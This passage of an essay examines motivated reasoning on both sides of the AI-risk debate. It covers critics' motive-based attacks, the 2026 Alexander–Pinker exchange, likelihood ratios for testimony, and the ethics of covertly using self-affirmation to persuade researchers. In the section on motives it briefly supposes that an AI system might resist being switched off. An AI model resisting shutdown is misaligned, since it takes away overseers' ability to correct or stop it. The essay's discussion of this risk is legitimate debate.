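When people openly accept the risk but stay in their jobs, a belief that they can help and a strong financial incentive together explain their choice better than denial does. It is harder to tell whether the belief is also a way of reducing dissonance. Researchers could learn more by asking new recruits why they joined and, two years later, why they stay. They could also ask recruits what evidence would persuade them to leave, then check whether they left when it arrived.

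### The charge against people who warn

People who warn about AI also have something to lose if they are wrong. Some of them earn their living from AI safety, have written books about the danger, or have friends who mostly share their fears. A researcher who gave up another career to work on AI safety could find it humiliating to learn that ordinary engineering would have been enough to make AI safe. If identity threat can make people who build AI dismiss alarming evidence, it can also bias campaigners against evidence that is reassuring.

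Critics of people worried about AI usually allege motives other than identity threat. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose creations are dangerous because of their "special genius", and that these men now seem to believe it. This would be the reverse of identity threat, because the risk argument would flatter the people who build AI. The risk argument could also appeal to critics of the companies, who can see themselves as among the few brave enough to face the danger.

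Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, blames a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Alexander replies that leaders such as Amodei gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the belief did not begin as marketing, though a company could still emphasise a sincere belief because investors find it exciting. Marcus thinks talk of extinction has brought the companies billions from investors, but he presents this as an effect of the warnings, and sincere warnings could have the same effect.

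Other attacks were less careful. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer left out Coxon's work at OpenAI, which Marcus says lasted more than two years. Marcus disagrees with Coxon about extinction but condemned the attempts to discredit him.

Duncan argues that the public should consider the rationalist community's history when deciding how far to trust its former members. The community, which popularised many AI risk arguments, is devoted to clear thinking, but its history includes what he calls abusive experiments and salvation stories. If members repeatedly accepted strange ideas on weak evidence, their opinion about another strange idea deserves less weight. But their history has little bearing on whether engineers at OpenAI are frightened, which a journalist can check by asking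 them.

Yampolskiy makes the opposite accusation, listing conflict of interest among the causes of scepticism about AI risk, along with ignorance of the literature and expertise in the wrong field. He also cites the suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's self-worth because it would outperform them, which is a different threat from guilt over having helped to build it. He calls sceptics smart and ethical, but defines denial as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. He relies largely on the consensus of the AI safety community, which attracts people who are already worried, so it cannot show that outsiders who disagree are in denial.

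### Alexander and Pinker

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, accusing him of treating people worried about AI as paranoid and of promoting personal attacks on them. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks such debates reward clever insults more than truth. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but repeated that most doom scenarios were preposterous and said that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

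Pinker's distinction is sound, but he has not always kept to it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that people worried about AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with the rationalist and effective altruist movements, and that the groups have some members in common. The overlap in membership doesn't show that the argument about AI risk is mistaken, though shared habits might explain a mistake if there is one.

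Pinker had in effect tried an affirming presentation by praising Alexander's intelligence and commitment to reason, but it did not mollify him. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he would have enjoyed watching Pinker squirm. One exchange proves little, and self-affirmation theory would not have predicted success anyway. Affirmation is supposed to concern an unrelated part of a person's life, but Pinker praised the same qualities that his criticism called into question.

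Alexander's better argument was about Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's simple errors, and in 2023 he doubted that the systems would improve exponentially. Both predictions failed, and Alexander concluded that Pinker was "just being stubborn". These failures are a fair reason to give less weight to Pinker's next forecast of AI progress. They do not show that he is stubborn, because he might have made the same mistakes by sincerely holding a poor theory of intelligence. They also have little bearing on whether a very capable system would want to kill people.

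In his November reply, Pinker pointed to Alexander's own record as a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Its authors had considered 2027, then about six weeks away, the single most likely year. Pinker acknowledged that their median dates were later, so 2027 could pass uneventfully without refuting them. Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire, quotes Pinker's description of such numbers as "moods with decimal points".

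That phrase is roughly equivalent to calling Pinker "stubborn", because each man is giving a psychological explanation for a belief that the other has defended with reasons. Robbins also notices that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Their quarrel over motives and manners may have made them look further apart than they are.

### When a motive matters

A person's motive cannot make an argument invalid. Even if Alexander warned about AI only to sell subscriptions, an AI system might still resist being switched off, and even if Pinker dismissed the danger only to defend his book about progress, extinction might still be very unlikely. A reader can examine the premises of either argument without knowing anything about who made it. C. S. Lewis mocked the habit of explaining why opponents are wrong before showing that they are, and called it "Bulverism".

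A speaker's incentives are relevant to testimony, however, because the listener has to rely on the speaker. Nobody outside the companies can check Coxon's report of what executives say in private. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is partly testimony too, since he has not published a calculation that others could repeat.

A speaker's motives matter most when the speaker would probably say the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose 60% of safety researchers would issue a warning if the danger were real and 20% would if it were not. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If pressure from friends and employers raised those figures to 90% and 75%, the ratio would fall to 1.2. The same calculation applies to a company researcher who says AI is safe. Testimony against the speaker's own interest usually deserves more weight, which is why Coxon's lost shares are relevant.

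Even if a witness is completely unreliable, that is no reason to believe the opposite of what he says. Someone who learns that an AI company exaggerates the danger to attract investors should disregard its warnings and return to whatever she believed before hearing them, but she has not learned that AI is safe. Likewise, a sceptic's financial interest in AI is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

It also helps to know whether a bias affects judgement and by how much. Murrie tested this in forensic psychologists by assigning them to a side at random. Most accusers in the AI dispute identify a possible motive and assume it had an effect. Nearly everyone who knows the subject well has some motive, so dismissing everyone who has one would leave few experts to consult.

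Bengio writes that cognitive biases probably still affect his own thinking, and he asks people with strong views on either side to explore the emotions behind their certainty. He thinks people who are certain of doom and people who ridicule the danger as science fiction are both failing to keep an open mind.

### Affirming people in order to persuade them

If defensiveness does distort researchers' judgement, relieving it before presenting the risk argument may seem kind. A self-affirmation essay contains no false claims and leaves the argument unchanged. Its defenders could compare it to giving students a quiet room for an exam, which helps them think without telling them what to answer.

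The comparison fails if the exercise works only when people do not know its purpose. Students know why the room is quiet, but psychologists usually hide the connection between the essay and the message, and some think the effect depends on hiding it. In an experiment, an ethics committee can approve the concealment and the researchers can explain it afterwards. A campaigner who asked AI engineers to write about friendship before a talk, and hid the reason, would be influencing them without giving them a chance to refuse. Many would feel manipulated if they found out, even if the talk was accurate.

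Yampolskiy hoped to find interventions that would reduce scepticism among AI researchers. That aim is reasonable only if the scepticism is mistaken, which is the question in dispute. Someone who wants researchers to judge better should be equally pleased when self-affirmation helps a worried researcher notice a flaw in the risk argument. Self-affirmation could also impair judgement. In the Madrid phone experiments, students who affirmed themselves before seeing an advertisement became worse at telling strong claims from weak ones.

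Identity-affirming framing raises fewer problems when it is honest. A speaker who believes that engineers' skills could help control AI can tell them so, and they can judge the claim for themselves. But choosing a gentle tone because she has decided her audience is defensive is a little condescending. Some of them will have rejected the argument for good reasons, and she may learn more by asking what those reasons are.

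An open version of the exercise would be easier to defend because it wouldn't trick anyone into listening. Before a debate, worried and sceptical researchers could all learn what self-affirmation is meant to do, write the essay if they wish, and then read the other side's best argument. If knowing the purpose does weaken the effect, the open version would probably change fewer minds than the covert one.
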